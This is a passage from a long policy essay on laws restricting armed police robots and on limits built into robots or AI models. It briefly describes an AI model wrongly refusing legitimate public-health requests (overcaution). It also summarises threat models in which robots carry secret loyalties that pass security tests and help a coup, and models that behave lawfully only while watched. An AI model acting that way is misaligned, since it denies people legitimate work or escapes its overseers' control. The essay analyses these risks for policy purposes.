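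The Asimov Act would not change what New York's police do today because, according to Manis, the department's own policy already forbids arming robots. But a department can rewrite its policy without asking the council, and New York has changed its approach to robots quickly before. The city shelved its robot dog under Mayor Bill de Blasio, then brought it back in 2023 under his successor, Eric Adams.

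The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3049* (2025), introduced by Senators Jabari Brisport and Julia Salazar, goes much further. It copies Int. 2240's definition of a robot almost word for word but treats a device as a weapon even if it is meant to cause only "nonlethal injury". It forbids police to use any robot in a way that "can potentially cause injury" or for surveillance, which it defines as any observation or monitoring of civilians. Under Spot's safety guide, people should stay two metres away, so an officer who walked one down a busy pavement might break the law if the bill passed. S3049 has no exception for emergencies or bomb disposal, but it names no penalty. Senators had introduced versions of it in the two previous sessions. Legilist's *S 3049* (2025) gives its latest action as 7 January 2026, when it was in the Senate's Codes Committee.

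A stricter 2021 bill in the Rhode Island Legislature would have barred officers from using even unarmed robots and drones, on duty or off, and barred departments from accepting money to buy them. According to Popular Science, a Montana proposal would have banned everyone, expressly including local police, from arming robots.

| | Machines covered | Harm forbidden, even without a weapon | Unarmed robots |
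|---|---|---|---|
| Int. 2240 (New York City, 2021) | Remote-controlled and autonomous robots, in terms broad enough to include drones | Use substantially likely to cause death or serious physical injury | Allowed |
| Asimov Act (New York City, 2026) | Robots but not drones | Use substantially likely to cause physical injury | Allowed |
| S3049 (New York State, 2025) | The same as Int. 2240 | Use that could cause any injury | Allowed, but not to observe civilians |
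| Rhode Island bill (2021) | Robots, drones and robot dogs | Use substantially likely to cause death or serious physical injury | Forbidden |

Weapons are easier to define than harm. The State Senate's text of New York's Responsible Robotics Act lists stun guns, chemical irritants and "kinetic impact projectiles", which include rubber bullets, so it would be hard to argue that these are not weapons. A complete ban could borrow that list. A definition of harm that uses "substantially likely" leaves room for argument about how likely an injury was, while one that uses "can potentially" covers almost anything a heavy machine does near people.

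Atlanta's proposed H.A.L.T. Act, which Council Member Liliana Bakhtiari introduced in 2026, would instead bar the city from buying or accepting "weaponized AI systems" or autonomous weapons. Bakhtiari says this would cover drones that fire Tasers, but a company could argue that a drone with a human pilot is neither. A ban on purchases also would not have stopped Dallas police from putting explosives on a robot they already owned. EFF's approach avoids this problem by restricting both purchase and use.

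None of the New York bills restrict the armed forces, because a city or state has little power over them. A ban that bound the military would have to come from Congress or a treaty.

### A gunman who is still shooting

The strongest objection to a complete ban is that it could allow people to come to harm through inaction. Asimov's first law forbids robots to do this, but the Asimov Act has no equivalent clause. Suppose a gunman has barricaded himself in a building and is shooting at people in the street. Police marksmen cannot see him, and officers who stormed the building would probably die. The police have a remote-controlled robot and explosives. Under a complete ban, they could not use the robot to stop him, and he might kill more people while they looked for another way.

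Some opponents of armed robots would argue that using one to kill a gunman is an execution. When San Francisco debated deadly robots in 2022, Tifanei Moyer, a civil rights lawyer, objected to letting police "execute citizens without a trial, jury, or judge", as The New Civil Rights Movement's *'ARE YOU KIDDING?!'* reports. But a police marksman who shoots a gunman to save his victims also acts without a trial, and few people think that is always wrong.

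A better reply is that police would rarely know they were facing such a clear case. In Dixmont, Maine, a man in a mental health crisis refused to leave his home and fired from a window at an armoured police vehicle. Police steered a robot carrying explosives up to the house by remote control. According to Wood, the blast brought the house down, but the man survived. He too fit the description of a barricaded gunman who was still shooting, but his target was an armoured vehicle, and the police might have been able to pull back and wait. A rule that allowed explosives against gunmen who are still firing could have allowed them in Dixmont too.

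Opponents of exemptions can accept that a ban might one day lead to a death and still support it, if they expect an exemption to lead to more deaths. Many people defend the absolute ban on torture in this way. The comparison is imperfect, because defenders of that ban hold that torture is always wrong, whereas killing a gunman to save his victims is usually lawful. The argument against exemptions therefore depends on how many deaths each policy would lead to. Manis knows of only one confirmed case in which American police killed someone with a robot, which suggests that a ban would seldom lead to a death. But with so few cases, it is also hard to show that police would often misuse an exemption.

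Supporters of a ban also say that police should send unarmed robots to find a gunman and talk to him. Int. 2240 and the Asimov Act would allow this. S3049 would not, because its clause against surveillance of civilians would cover a robot watching a gunman through a camera. The bill's sponsors would have to narrow that clause before they could offer unarmed robots as the alternative.

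## The case for an exemption with conditions

Some people accept that police may occasionally need a robot that can apply force, but would allow it only for purposes listed in law, with a named official's approval and a public report afterwards. They think the worst arrangement is to have no rule at all, as in most of the United States. With either a ban or a conditional permission, officers know whether and when they may use an armed robot. Without a rule, commanders have to decide during a stand-off, as they did in Dallas in 2016.

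Anyone who opposes armed robots will prefer a ban to no law at all, but it is less clear that a law permitting their use would be better than no law. American police have rarely used force through robots where no law addressed it, and some departments may have held back because nobody had told them it was allowed. Written permission would remove that doubt. The argument for conditions is therefore mostly about the future. If departments keep buying robots and drones, some officers will probably use them for force whether or not a rule exists, and it is easier to write the rule before that happens.

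### Why force needs its own rules

*Police Robots* is a template for such rules from the Policing Project, a policy group at New York University's law school. It covers ground robots and drones and is meant for legislators, police departments and robot makers. The group thinks these machines have value for public safety but also threaten civil rights and racial justice, and it calls the need for "balanced regulation" urgent. Separate parts of the template deal with openness and democratic control, force and weapons, and searches and surveillance.

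It makes sense to require separate approval for robots to use force. A city council that lets police buy a robot to look round corners has not agreed to let it carry tear gas, and a single approval for "robots" would make it unclear whether the council had agreed to both.

Remote-controlled force also raises a problthat ordinary police rules were not written to address. An operator who is out of danger can often wait before using force, but danger also makes officers cautious about going in. A department that would not risk six officers to arrest someone suspected of a minor crime might send a robot, and once it is inside, the operator can use force with little personal risk.

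Supporters of conditions can answer this worry with rules. The law can limit force to cases where a person is in danger. It can also require approval from a second person, who may be less caught up in the chase than the operator. If police must report every use of force, researchers can check whether force becomes more common after a department gets a robot that can apply it.

### San Francisco and Oakland

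San Francisco tried to write rules of this kind in 2022, after California began to require local approval for police military equipment. EFF (2022) published the draft's key passage, which allowed police to use their robots for training, arrests, "critical incidents", emergencies, warrants and checks on suspicious devices. It allowed deadly force only when members of the public or officers were in imminent danger of death and that danger "outweighs any other force option available to SFPD".

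The draft was stricter than state law on one point, since state law also allows deadly force against a threat of serious injury. But the last phrase is unclear, because a danger cannot outweigh an option. The drafters presumably meant that nothing else would work, which is a much clearer test. The passage also didn't require any specific person to approve a killing, and it set no conditions for less-lethal force.

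The EFF objected most to the list of occasions. It warned that police could bring armed robots to every arrest and every search with a warrant, and perhaps to protests, depending on how they read "critical". The draft's second sentence would still have limited when police could kill someone, but the EFF had found a real gap, since the draft did not restrict the decision to bring a robot that was ready to use deadly force.

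The Board of Supervisors approved the policy on 29 November by eight votes to three. According to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022), it would have let police use remote-controlled robots carrying explosives in extreme situations where lives were at stake and no alternative was available. Only a few high-ranking officers could approve such a use. This restriction fixed one of the gaps in the draft, but it left approval entirely to the police.

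This was the first of two votes the policy needed. At the second vote a week later, after the public backlash, the supervisors unanimously banned deadly force by robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. The ban appears to have lasted, since it was still in the city's policy when the EFF criticised that policy in 2026. San Francisco therefore bans the deadly force its police asked for, but has no equivalent rule on the less-lethal force that Governor Newsom later defended in his veto message.

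Oakland's police department proposed a similar policy in October 2022 and dropped it within a week after a public outcry, according to the EFF. Har and Lauer report that when San Francisco voted, it and Oakland were the only cities in California where police had publicly discussed robots as part of the new approval process.

Supporters of conditions can point out that the public got a say in both cities only because state law required the police to ask. Opponents can reply that residents rejected the idea altogether once they heard the question. Neither city kept its policy long enough for anyone to learn whether the conditions would have worked.

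### What Massachusetts bill H.5444 would allow

Massachusetts has come closer to passing a law. Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore filed an early version in 2023 with the support of Boston Dynamics, a drone industry association and the ACLU of Massachusetts. In May 2026 the state's House of Representatives passed a later version, H.5444, by 155 to 1. According to Young in *Mass. House approves `weaponized' drone bill*, the one opponent, John Gaskey, did not speak on the bill. Michael Day, who introduced the bill on the floor, spoke of a man who had planned to bomb a Tennessee substation with a drone and a teenager who had planned to attack a pride parade in Phoenix. Both were private attackers, so their cases don't help decide what police should be allowed to do.

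The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* contains three main prohibitions:

- Nobody may knowingly make, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot fitted with a weapon.
- Nobody may use a robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime or to criminally harass someone.
- Nobody may use a robot to physically restrain a person, or try to.

The bill covers drones and ground robots, whether they follow an operator's commands or their own sensors. It defines a weapon as any device designed to threaten, kill, incapacitate or injure a person, which includes tear gas and rubber bullets. The penalties are far heavier than the fines in California's AB 2681. A first conviction for arming a robot would bring at least 18 months in custody, with no suspended sentence, and a fourth would bring 10 to 15 years in state prison.

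The exemptions take all three of the forms that a legislature can write down.

| Who | Form of exemption | What the bill would let them do |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department and Massachusetts National Guard | Scope exclusion | Anything, since none of the bill applies to them |
| Defence companies | Scope exclusion for Defense Department contracts; otherwise a waiver from the state's Attorney General | Whatever the contract or waiver covers |
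| Developers of technology that stops people arming robots | Waiver from the Attorney General | Development and testing |
| Educators and entertainers | Waiver from the Attorney General | Whatever the waiver covers |
| Police | Conditional exception | Dispose of bombs, destroy property during a deadly threat, and train or test for some of this work |

Unlike the waivers for developers, educators and entertainers, the waiver for defence companies is not tied to a purpose, so an Attorney General could in principle let such a company build armed robots for any customer. Much would depend on the rules for granting waivers, which the bill leaves the Attorney General to write.

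The exclusion for the National Guard could also produce an odd result. If a governor called out the Guard to help police during a riot, the police would be bound by every condition in the bill, while the soldiers beside them could use armed robots without breaking it. Other law on force would still apply to the soldiers.

#### What police could do

Police could not use an armed robot against a person under H.5444, though some summaries suggest otherwise. Young wrote that police could still use armed robots for "bomb disposal or imminent threats", and the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* refers to emergencies involving imminent threats. When someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, the text allows only "the destruction of property". Police could use a robot to blow open a door and reach a hostage, but not to repeat the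 Dallas killing or send in tear gas. The ban on restraint has no police exception, so an officer could not use even an unarmed robot to pin a suspect to the ground.

H.5444 has many of the safeguards that supporters of conditions want, but it applies them to much the same narrow uses as AB 2681. San Francisco's abandoned policy is a closer model for someone who thinks police may need to use force on people with a robot.

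The property exception may be wider than it looks, because the bill does not require police to make sure nobody is inside. After a blast like the one in Dixmont, officers in Massachusetts could argue they had only meant to destroy a wall. A court might not believe them, but the legislature could prevent the argument by adding that the destruction must not be likely to injure anyone.

The exception also does not require a person to steer the robot. Police using an autonomous robot for a permitted purpose could let it decide when to set off a charge against a door. Supporters of conditions would probably want to limit the exception to remote-controlled robots. This would restrict police little, since bomb squads already use them.

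The text also appears to have two drafting mistakes. It allows training and testing for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)", but clause (iii) is the training clause, and bomb disposal is in clause (i). Under a literal reading, police could dispose of bombs with an armed robot but not train for it. The exception also covers only possessing and operating an armed robot, so a company that sold one to the police, or an officer who attached the explosives, would seem to need some other permission. This is less of a problem for disrupters, the devices that bomb squads fire at suspicious packages to break them apart, because they are designed for use on bombs and so are probably not weapons under the bill.

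#### Warrants, reports and lawsuits

Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot, or one with a disrupter, onto private property or use it for surveillance whenever an officer would need a warrant to do the same. If an officer could go in without one, as in many emergencies, so could the robot. The rule therefore closes a possible loophole without adding a new obstacle. It doesn't cover unarmed robots. The 2023 version seems to have been broader, since the ACLU of Massachusetts described it as requiring a warrant whenever a robot entered private property, except in urgent circumstances.

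Each quarter, police departments would have to report every use of a robot with a weapon or disrupter to the state's public safety office, which would publish the reports once a year. A report would give the date and time, the target and purpose, the legal reason, whether the robot carried a weapon, and whether police had a warrant. It would not have to say who approved the use, whether a person steered the robot, or whether anyone was hurt. Leaving out injuries is the hardest omission to defend, because the reports could show how often police used these robots but not what happened to the people nearby.

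San Francisco's policy required a senior officer to approve each use, but the bill does not. It requires the state's public safety secretary to write regulations on the permitted police uses. Those regulations could include an approval rule, but a later secretary could remove it.

Finally, anyone could sue over harm from a violation, ask for damages or a court order, and recover legal fees if they won. This may be the most useful safeguard, since it does not depend on a prosecutor being willing to charge a police officer. But people can sue only if they know what happened, and someone whom police had watched from an armed drone without a warrant might never find out.

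### What happened after July 2026

The Senate did not vote separately on H.5444 before 31 July, the old deadline for formal business. The bill was still with the Senate Committee on Ways and Means on 16 July, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). Mintz had suggested that lawmakers might add the ban to a large economic development bill, and the Senate did so the following week. The Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026) describes the amendment as a ban with an exemption for the military, waivers for defence companies, and a process for police to use armed robots against bombs "with a proper warrant". The description does not mention destroying property, so the Senate's exception for police may be narrower than the House's.

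The House rejected the Senate's version of the whole bill on 30 July, and each chamber appointed three negotiators (Massachusetts Legislature, *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth*, 2026). In earlier sessions, the negotiators would have had one day left. New rules now allow lawmakers to vote on negotiated bills after July (Healy, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore, so when will Beacon Hill*, 2026).

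Lawmakers have been slow to use the extra time. In mid-November, 13 bills were unfinished, and the House majority leader did not expect to complete them all (Lisinski, *Lower your expectations*, 2026). The economic development bill is probably one of the 13. Neither chamber held a roll-call vote in the last full week of November (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27*, 2026). On 3 December, lawmakers still could not say whether every bill would reach the governor (Lisinski, *Amid legislative freeze, annual spending bill is already one of the latest*, 2026). Any bill that does not get there by 5 January 2027 expires, and its supporters will have to start again.

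An earlier version of the ban was awaiting final approval in August 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Killer Robots Targeted in Statehouses From Boston to Sacramento* (2024). The Senate had also put a ban into that year's economic development bill, but negotiators removed it, according to Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Moves To Pull The Plug On Armed Robots* (2026), a local report written with AI assistance. The 155 to 1 vote is therefore a poor guide to whether the ban will become law.

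### Do conditions make armed robots acceptable?

Opponents of armed robots worry that a list of conditions gives official approval to something police have hardly ever done. A department with written permission can ask for money to buy armed robots and time to train with them, and its officers may then look for occasions to use them. The EFF expects "mission creep", in which police start using equipment meant for extreme situations in everyday ones. It also doubts that judges would enforce the main condition, because it thinks they have often been lax about what counts as an imminent threat.

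Police do not always buy the equipment they are allowed to use. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that companies had offered police specialised claymore mines to end stand-offs, and body cameras with facial recognition, but that departments had not wanted them. This is limited evidence, and it is weaker for armed robots, which police in San Francisco and Oakland did want permission to use.

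Careful drafting could reduce the risk. A law could forbid police from keeping weapons mounted on robots and let them attach one only after a senior officer had approved its use in that incident. Police could not then bring an armed robot to a routine arrest. The EFF's main complaint about San Francisco's draft was that it would have let them do so. The permission could also expire after a few years unless the legislature renewed it.

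Civil liberties groups accept some exceptions for police. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts called armed robots "an unacceptable threat to our safety and basic rights", yet the group backed the 2023 bill, which let police use them to dispose of explosives. In California, the ACLU attacked SB 93, which exempted police entirely. An exception for bomb disposal does much less than a full exemption to make force against people seem normal. However, the ACLU's summary of the 2023 bill mentions only bomb disposal as a police use, and H.5444 now also lets police destroy property.

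### Do conditions get in the way during emergencies?

Police chiefs make the opposite complaint, that a list drawn up in advance will leave out some real emergencies. Their objection to AB 2681 also applies to H.5444, because neither bill would let a remote-controlled robot carry tear gas to a barricaded gunman. In Massachusetts, the consequences for an officer could be much worse. A sergeant who sent in the gas anyway and saved a hostage would have operated an armed robot for a purpose the bill does not allow, and might face at least 18 months in custody. A prosecutor might not bring charges, or a jury might accept a defence of necessity, but few officers would want to rely on either.

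This is a good argument against that penalty for officers on duty, and perhaps for adding less-lethal force to the list. It is a weaker argument against having conditions at all, because prior approval is the only usual condition that takes time while someone is in danger. The warrant rule already allows for emergencies, and police write the reports afterwards.

How much the delay in getting a chief's approval matters depends on the machine. A bomb-disposal robot takes long enough to prepare that officers could usually telephone a chief before it arrived. A drone could reach a shooter in a school within a minute or two, and waiting for a chief to answer might defeat the purpose of sending it. A legislature that wanted to allow both machines could let the commander at the scene approve less-lethal force and require the chief's approval for deadly force.

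## The case for limits that hold whoever operates the robot

Some people want to build limits into the robot itself, the AI model that runs it or the contract of sale, so that they apply to whoever operates the robot. They think a company should not sell a government a version without the limits, even if the law exempts that government's police or soldiers. An army would have little use for a robot that could never hurt anyone, so supporters usually want narrower limits. For example, a robot might be built not to fire on a peaceful crowd, or a contract might forbid the buyer to let an AI model choose whom to kill.

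The main argument for such limits is that soldiers and police can refuse an unlawful order, while an obedient robot cannot.

### Why refusal matters

A ruler who wants to use force illegally against his own people needs officers to pass on his orders, police to make arrests and soldiers to fire, and any of them may refuse. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops into the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving the order. The lawmakers voted against martial law within hours.

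Refusal does not always prevent harm. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, other officers led the troops in, and the army killed at least several hundred people. But refusal is common enough that international standards protect it. Under the United Nations principles on police force, governments should not punish officers who refuse to use unlawful force. Officers also cannot use superior orders as a defense if they knew that an order to use deadly force was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable chance to refuse it.

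If a state replaced most of its soldiers with obedient autonomous robots, a ruler would need the agreement of only the few people who controlled the robots to use force. Supporters conclude that machines used by the state need limits that act as a check on rulers, as soldiers' ability to refuse orders does now.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025). They describe several ways a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into military robots, which would pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for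 themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than their opponents.

A rule that government robots must refuse to help in a coup most directly addresses the loss of human soldiers who could refuse to take part. It does little about secret loyalties, because a company that can build a limit into a robot can also make the robot secretly obey someone. Davidson and his co-authors therefore also want AI developers to check their systems for secret loyalties, and governments to buy from several independent suppliers.

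The argument is weaker for remote-controlled robots, because each still has an operator who can refuse. Police robots today are mostly autonomous only in how they move and observe, so the danger lies largely in the future. But remote control can still reduce the number of people who have to agree. If one operator can direct fifty armed drones, a ruler needs one willing person instead of fifty. The operator also never has to face the crowd, in which a soldier might recognise a neighbour.

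Surveillance raises the same worry. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff to watch about 16 million people. An AI model that could read messages and compile files would do much of that work without employees who might warn a suspect or leak a document.

Even so, a state could keep this check without robots that refuse orders, by requiring a human decision for every use of force and capping the number of robots that one person may direct. These rules would be simpler than teaching a machine when to refuse. A ruler would also probably need months to replace thousands of reluctant operators, but might remove a built-in limit overnight with a software update, unless its makers had found a way to prevent that. The case for built-in limits is therefore strongest where a state has already decided to use autonomous robots and has few people left who could refuse orders.

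### What a robot would do with an unlawful order

A robot that can refuse orders needs some standard for when to do so. In *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), four legal scholars propose the law. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes positions, such as government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law even on direct orders. Current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so programmers do not have to translate each law into code, as earlier scholars assumed they would. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents obey the law before entrusting them with power.

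The proposal concerns AI agents that do computer-based work, but it extends naturally to an autonomous robot run by a similar model. Suppose a police commander orders such a robot to clear a square by firing rubber bullets into a peaceful crowd. The robot would have to work out whether anyone was threatening violence and whether a warning or another milder step might be enough, then compare those facts with the law on police use of force. If the order was clearly unlawful, the robot would refuse to fire, tell the commander why and keep a record.

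The robot would not arrest the commander or defend the crowd. A duty to obey the law is much narrower than a duty to enforce it, and a robot that turned its weapons on its operators whenever it judged them criminals would be extremely dangerous.

Many orders would be hard for a robot to judge. American military law lets soldiers presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A robot that followed the same rule would refuse to take part in a massacre but might carry out a wrongful arrest. A stricter robot would block more unlawful orders but also delay more lawful ones. It could refer doubtful cases to a judge or an official outside the commander's control, but this would be too slow for many emergencies.

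A commander could also lie to the robot. If he told it that the crowd had guns, it would need to check this with its own cameras, as a soldier in the square would with his own eyes. A ruler who controlled the robots' data could probably deceive a whole fleet more easily than a regiment.

The operator of a remote-controlled robot already has a duty to refuse unlawful orders. The robot's software could still block a few dangerous actions, such as firing a rubber bullet at someone's head, without reasoning about the law.

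Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could place duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, since it already places duties on some other entities that aren't legal persons. She doubts that training can make a model reliably obey the law. Some models have deceived people or broken explicit rules in experiments, so a model might seem law-abiding in tests but behave differently when nobody is checking. That would be a serious flaw in a safeguard that might be needed only once, during an attempted coup.

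### Axon and Skydio

Most of the limits that companies have placed on state customers are promises and contract terms, such as the 2022 pledge by six robot makers not to arm general-purpose robots.

In 2022 a board of outside experts that advised Axon on the ethics of its products voted eight to four against even a small police trial of a drone that carried a Taser. That June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools anyway. A person would have controlled each drone remotely and decided when to fire. Within days the company paused the project and nine of the board's twelve members resigned.

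The board could advise Axon but not stop it. Its objections may have added to the backlash that EFF says led to the pause, but the pause does not commit Axon to anything.

Skydio had gone further and published a principle against arming its drones. Police usually direct these drones remotely, though the drones can avoid obstacles by themselves. The principle was still online in June 2026 when chief executive Adam Bry distanced the company from it, according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026). Bry said that arming drones was "not our place to decide" and that companies that draw ethical red lines end up "on the wrong side of moral questions".

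### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, lost a customer after keeping its limits on how the model could be used. The case concerned a model rather than a robot, but one of the limits was about autonomous weapons. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts in detail.

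American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

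Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

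On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next day, however, his chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

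Anthropic's two limits existed only in its contract. The court found that the company could not enforce them technically, see how the department used Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. If an official had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic might never have known. The dispute therefore tested whether a government would accept a limit set by a supplier, but left open whether a limit built into the model would have worked.

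#### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also held that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. But she accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

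The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that good intentions made no difference. It accepted that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the department could not use an old version for ever.

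Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion and deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's reasoning could make limits built into a model harder to defend than limits written into a contract. The judges worried about what a company might train a model to do, although Anthropic had asked only for contractual promises. A company that trained its model to refuse to run autonomous weapons would openly be doing much of what the judges feared. A model that refused only unlawful orders might be easier to defend, since the department has no right to use it unlawfully.

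Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems.

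#### A general rule for suppliers

While the cases were under way, Trump made the government's position a general policy. His June 2026 order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The order also requires an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

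The memorandum does not clearly forbid a limit that is already in a model when the government buys it. Officials would know about the limit and could approve it. The memorandum also requires AI systems to operate lawfully, which is what a law-following model is supposed to do. But the executive branch would decide whether to accept the limit, which is supposed to block that branch's own unlawful orders. Instead of relying on such a limit, the memorandum makes commanders and heads of agencies responsible for lawful use.

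### Why many people would leave the decision to governments

Supporters of the government's position say that elected leaders should decide when the state uses force, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. They also argue that if Anthropic may forbid autonomous weapons, another company could forbid the army to defend an ally whose politics its owner dislikes. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the department in court, said in a statement that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

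A supplier's limit could also hinder officers during an attack. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its two limits. But if officers did have to call for an exception, they could not safely rely on getting one while a missile was on its way.

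This objection is strongest against limits that are stricter than the law. Anthropic's probably were, since the department was asking only for lawful uses and American law does not ban autonomous weapons. A robot that follows the law would leave the legislature free to decide what force is lawful, and would refuse only what the legislature or the constitution had forbidden. The legislature could also write the limit itself and require it in every robot the state buys, so that no company would have a veto.

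Neither arrangement would fully protect against a bad government. A ruler who controlled the legislature could repeal the limit, and one who controlled the official interpretation of the law could have his lawyers declare almost any order lawful. In such a country, elections would no longer give the ruler much claim to obedience, and a company's refusal might be one of the few checks left. But companies would have to judge when that point had come, and they could be wrong or have selfish reasons for claiming it had.

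A machine may also misjudge what is lawful. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was presumably doing legitimate work that resembled something dangerous, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. If a robot wrongly refused to stop a gunman, someone could die before anyone had time to fix the error. Soldiers make such mistakes too, but they don't all make the same one, whereas a single error could stop every robot in a force at once if they all ran the same model.

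Two of the appeal judges had this uncertainty in mind at the May 2026 hearing. "This is a fundamental black box", said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a reason not to trust a model's refusals, but it is at least as good a reason not to let the model decide whom to shoot, as Amodei argued. A state that thinks a model cannot recognise an unlawful order should also doubt that it can tell a lawful target from a civilian. Designers could reduce the risk of mistaken refusals by having the model refuse only flagrantly unlawful orders, such as an order to fire on people who are plainly unarmed and peaceful.

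Finally, a customer that dislikes one company's limits can buy from another. Michael told reporters that by September 2026 the Defense Department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that military users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster, and that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Davidson and his co-authors also recommend using several suppliers, to protect against secret loyalties, but this makes it easier for a government to avoid any one supplier's limits.

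One company's refusal can still cause delay and draw public attention. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), so staff at rival companies may press for similar limits. But the limits would reliably bind a government only if a law required every supplier to include them. That law would also have to cover robots and models that the state builds itself, because NSPM-11 already allows agencies to develop their own AI where commercial products are unsuitable.

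## What European Union law demands of an armed police robot

Supporters of exemptions say that police who are exempt from a robot law still have to obey other laws. The European Union (EU) is a good place to test this claim because it has both a detailed safety law for machines and the AI Act, a 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended both laws in July 2026. Human rights law limits when a European officer may use force, with or without a robot. But the EU's rules on machines and AI, which apply before anyone gets hurt, require very little of an armed police robot. Under those rules, a police force would take on more duties by adding face recognition to a robot than by adding a tear gas launcher.

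Three imaginary machines make the rules easier to follow:

- The gas robot is a tracked vehicle that a company designs for the police and fits with a tear gas launcher.
- The armed dog is a four-legged robot sold for inspecting factories. A police force buys one and bolts the same launcher onto it.
- The face-recognition dog is the armed dog with extra software that compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist.

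The AI Act applies only to AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions. A robot that an officer steers and fires by remote control may contain no such system, in which case the Act does not apply to it. Some remote-controlled robots use AI to keep their balance, but the Act would then cover the balancing software and not the officer's decision to fire. To consider the case where the Act is most likely to apply, this section assumes that all three machines are autonomous, with software that both navigates and decides when to fire the launcher.

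### The exclusion for armies and national security

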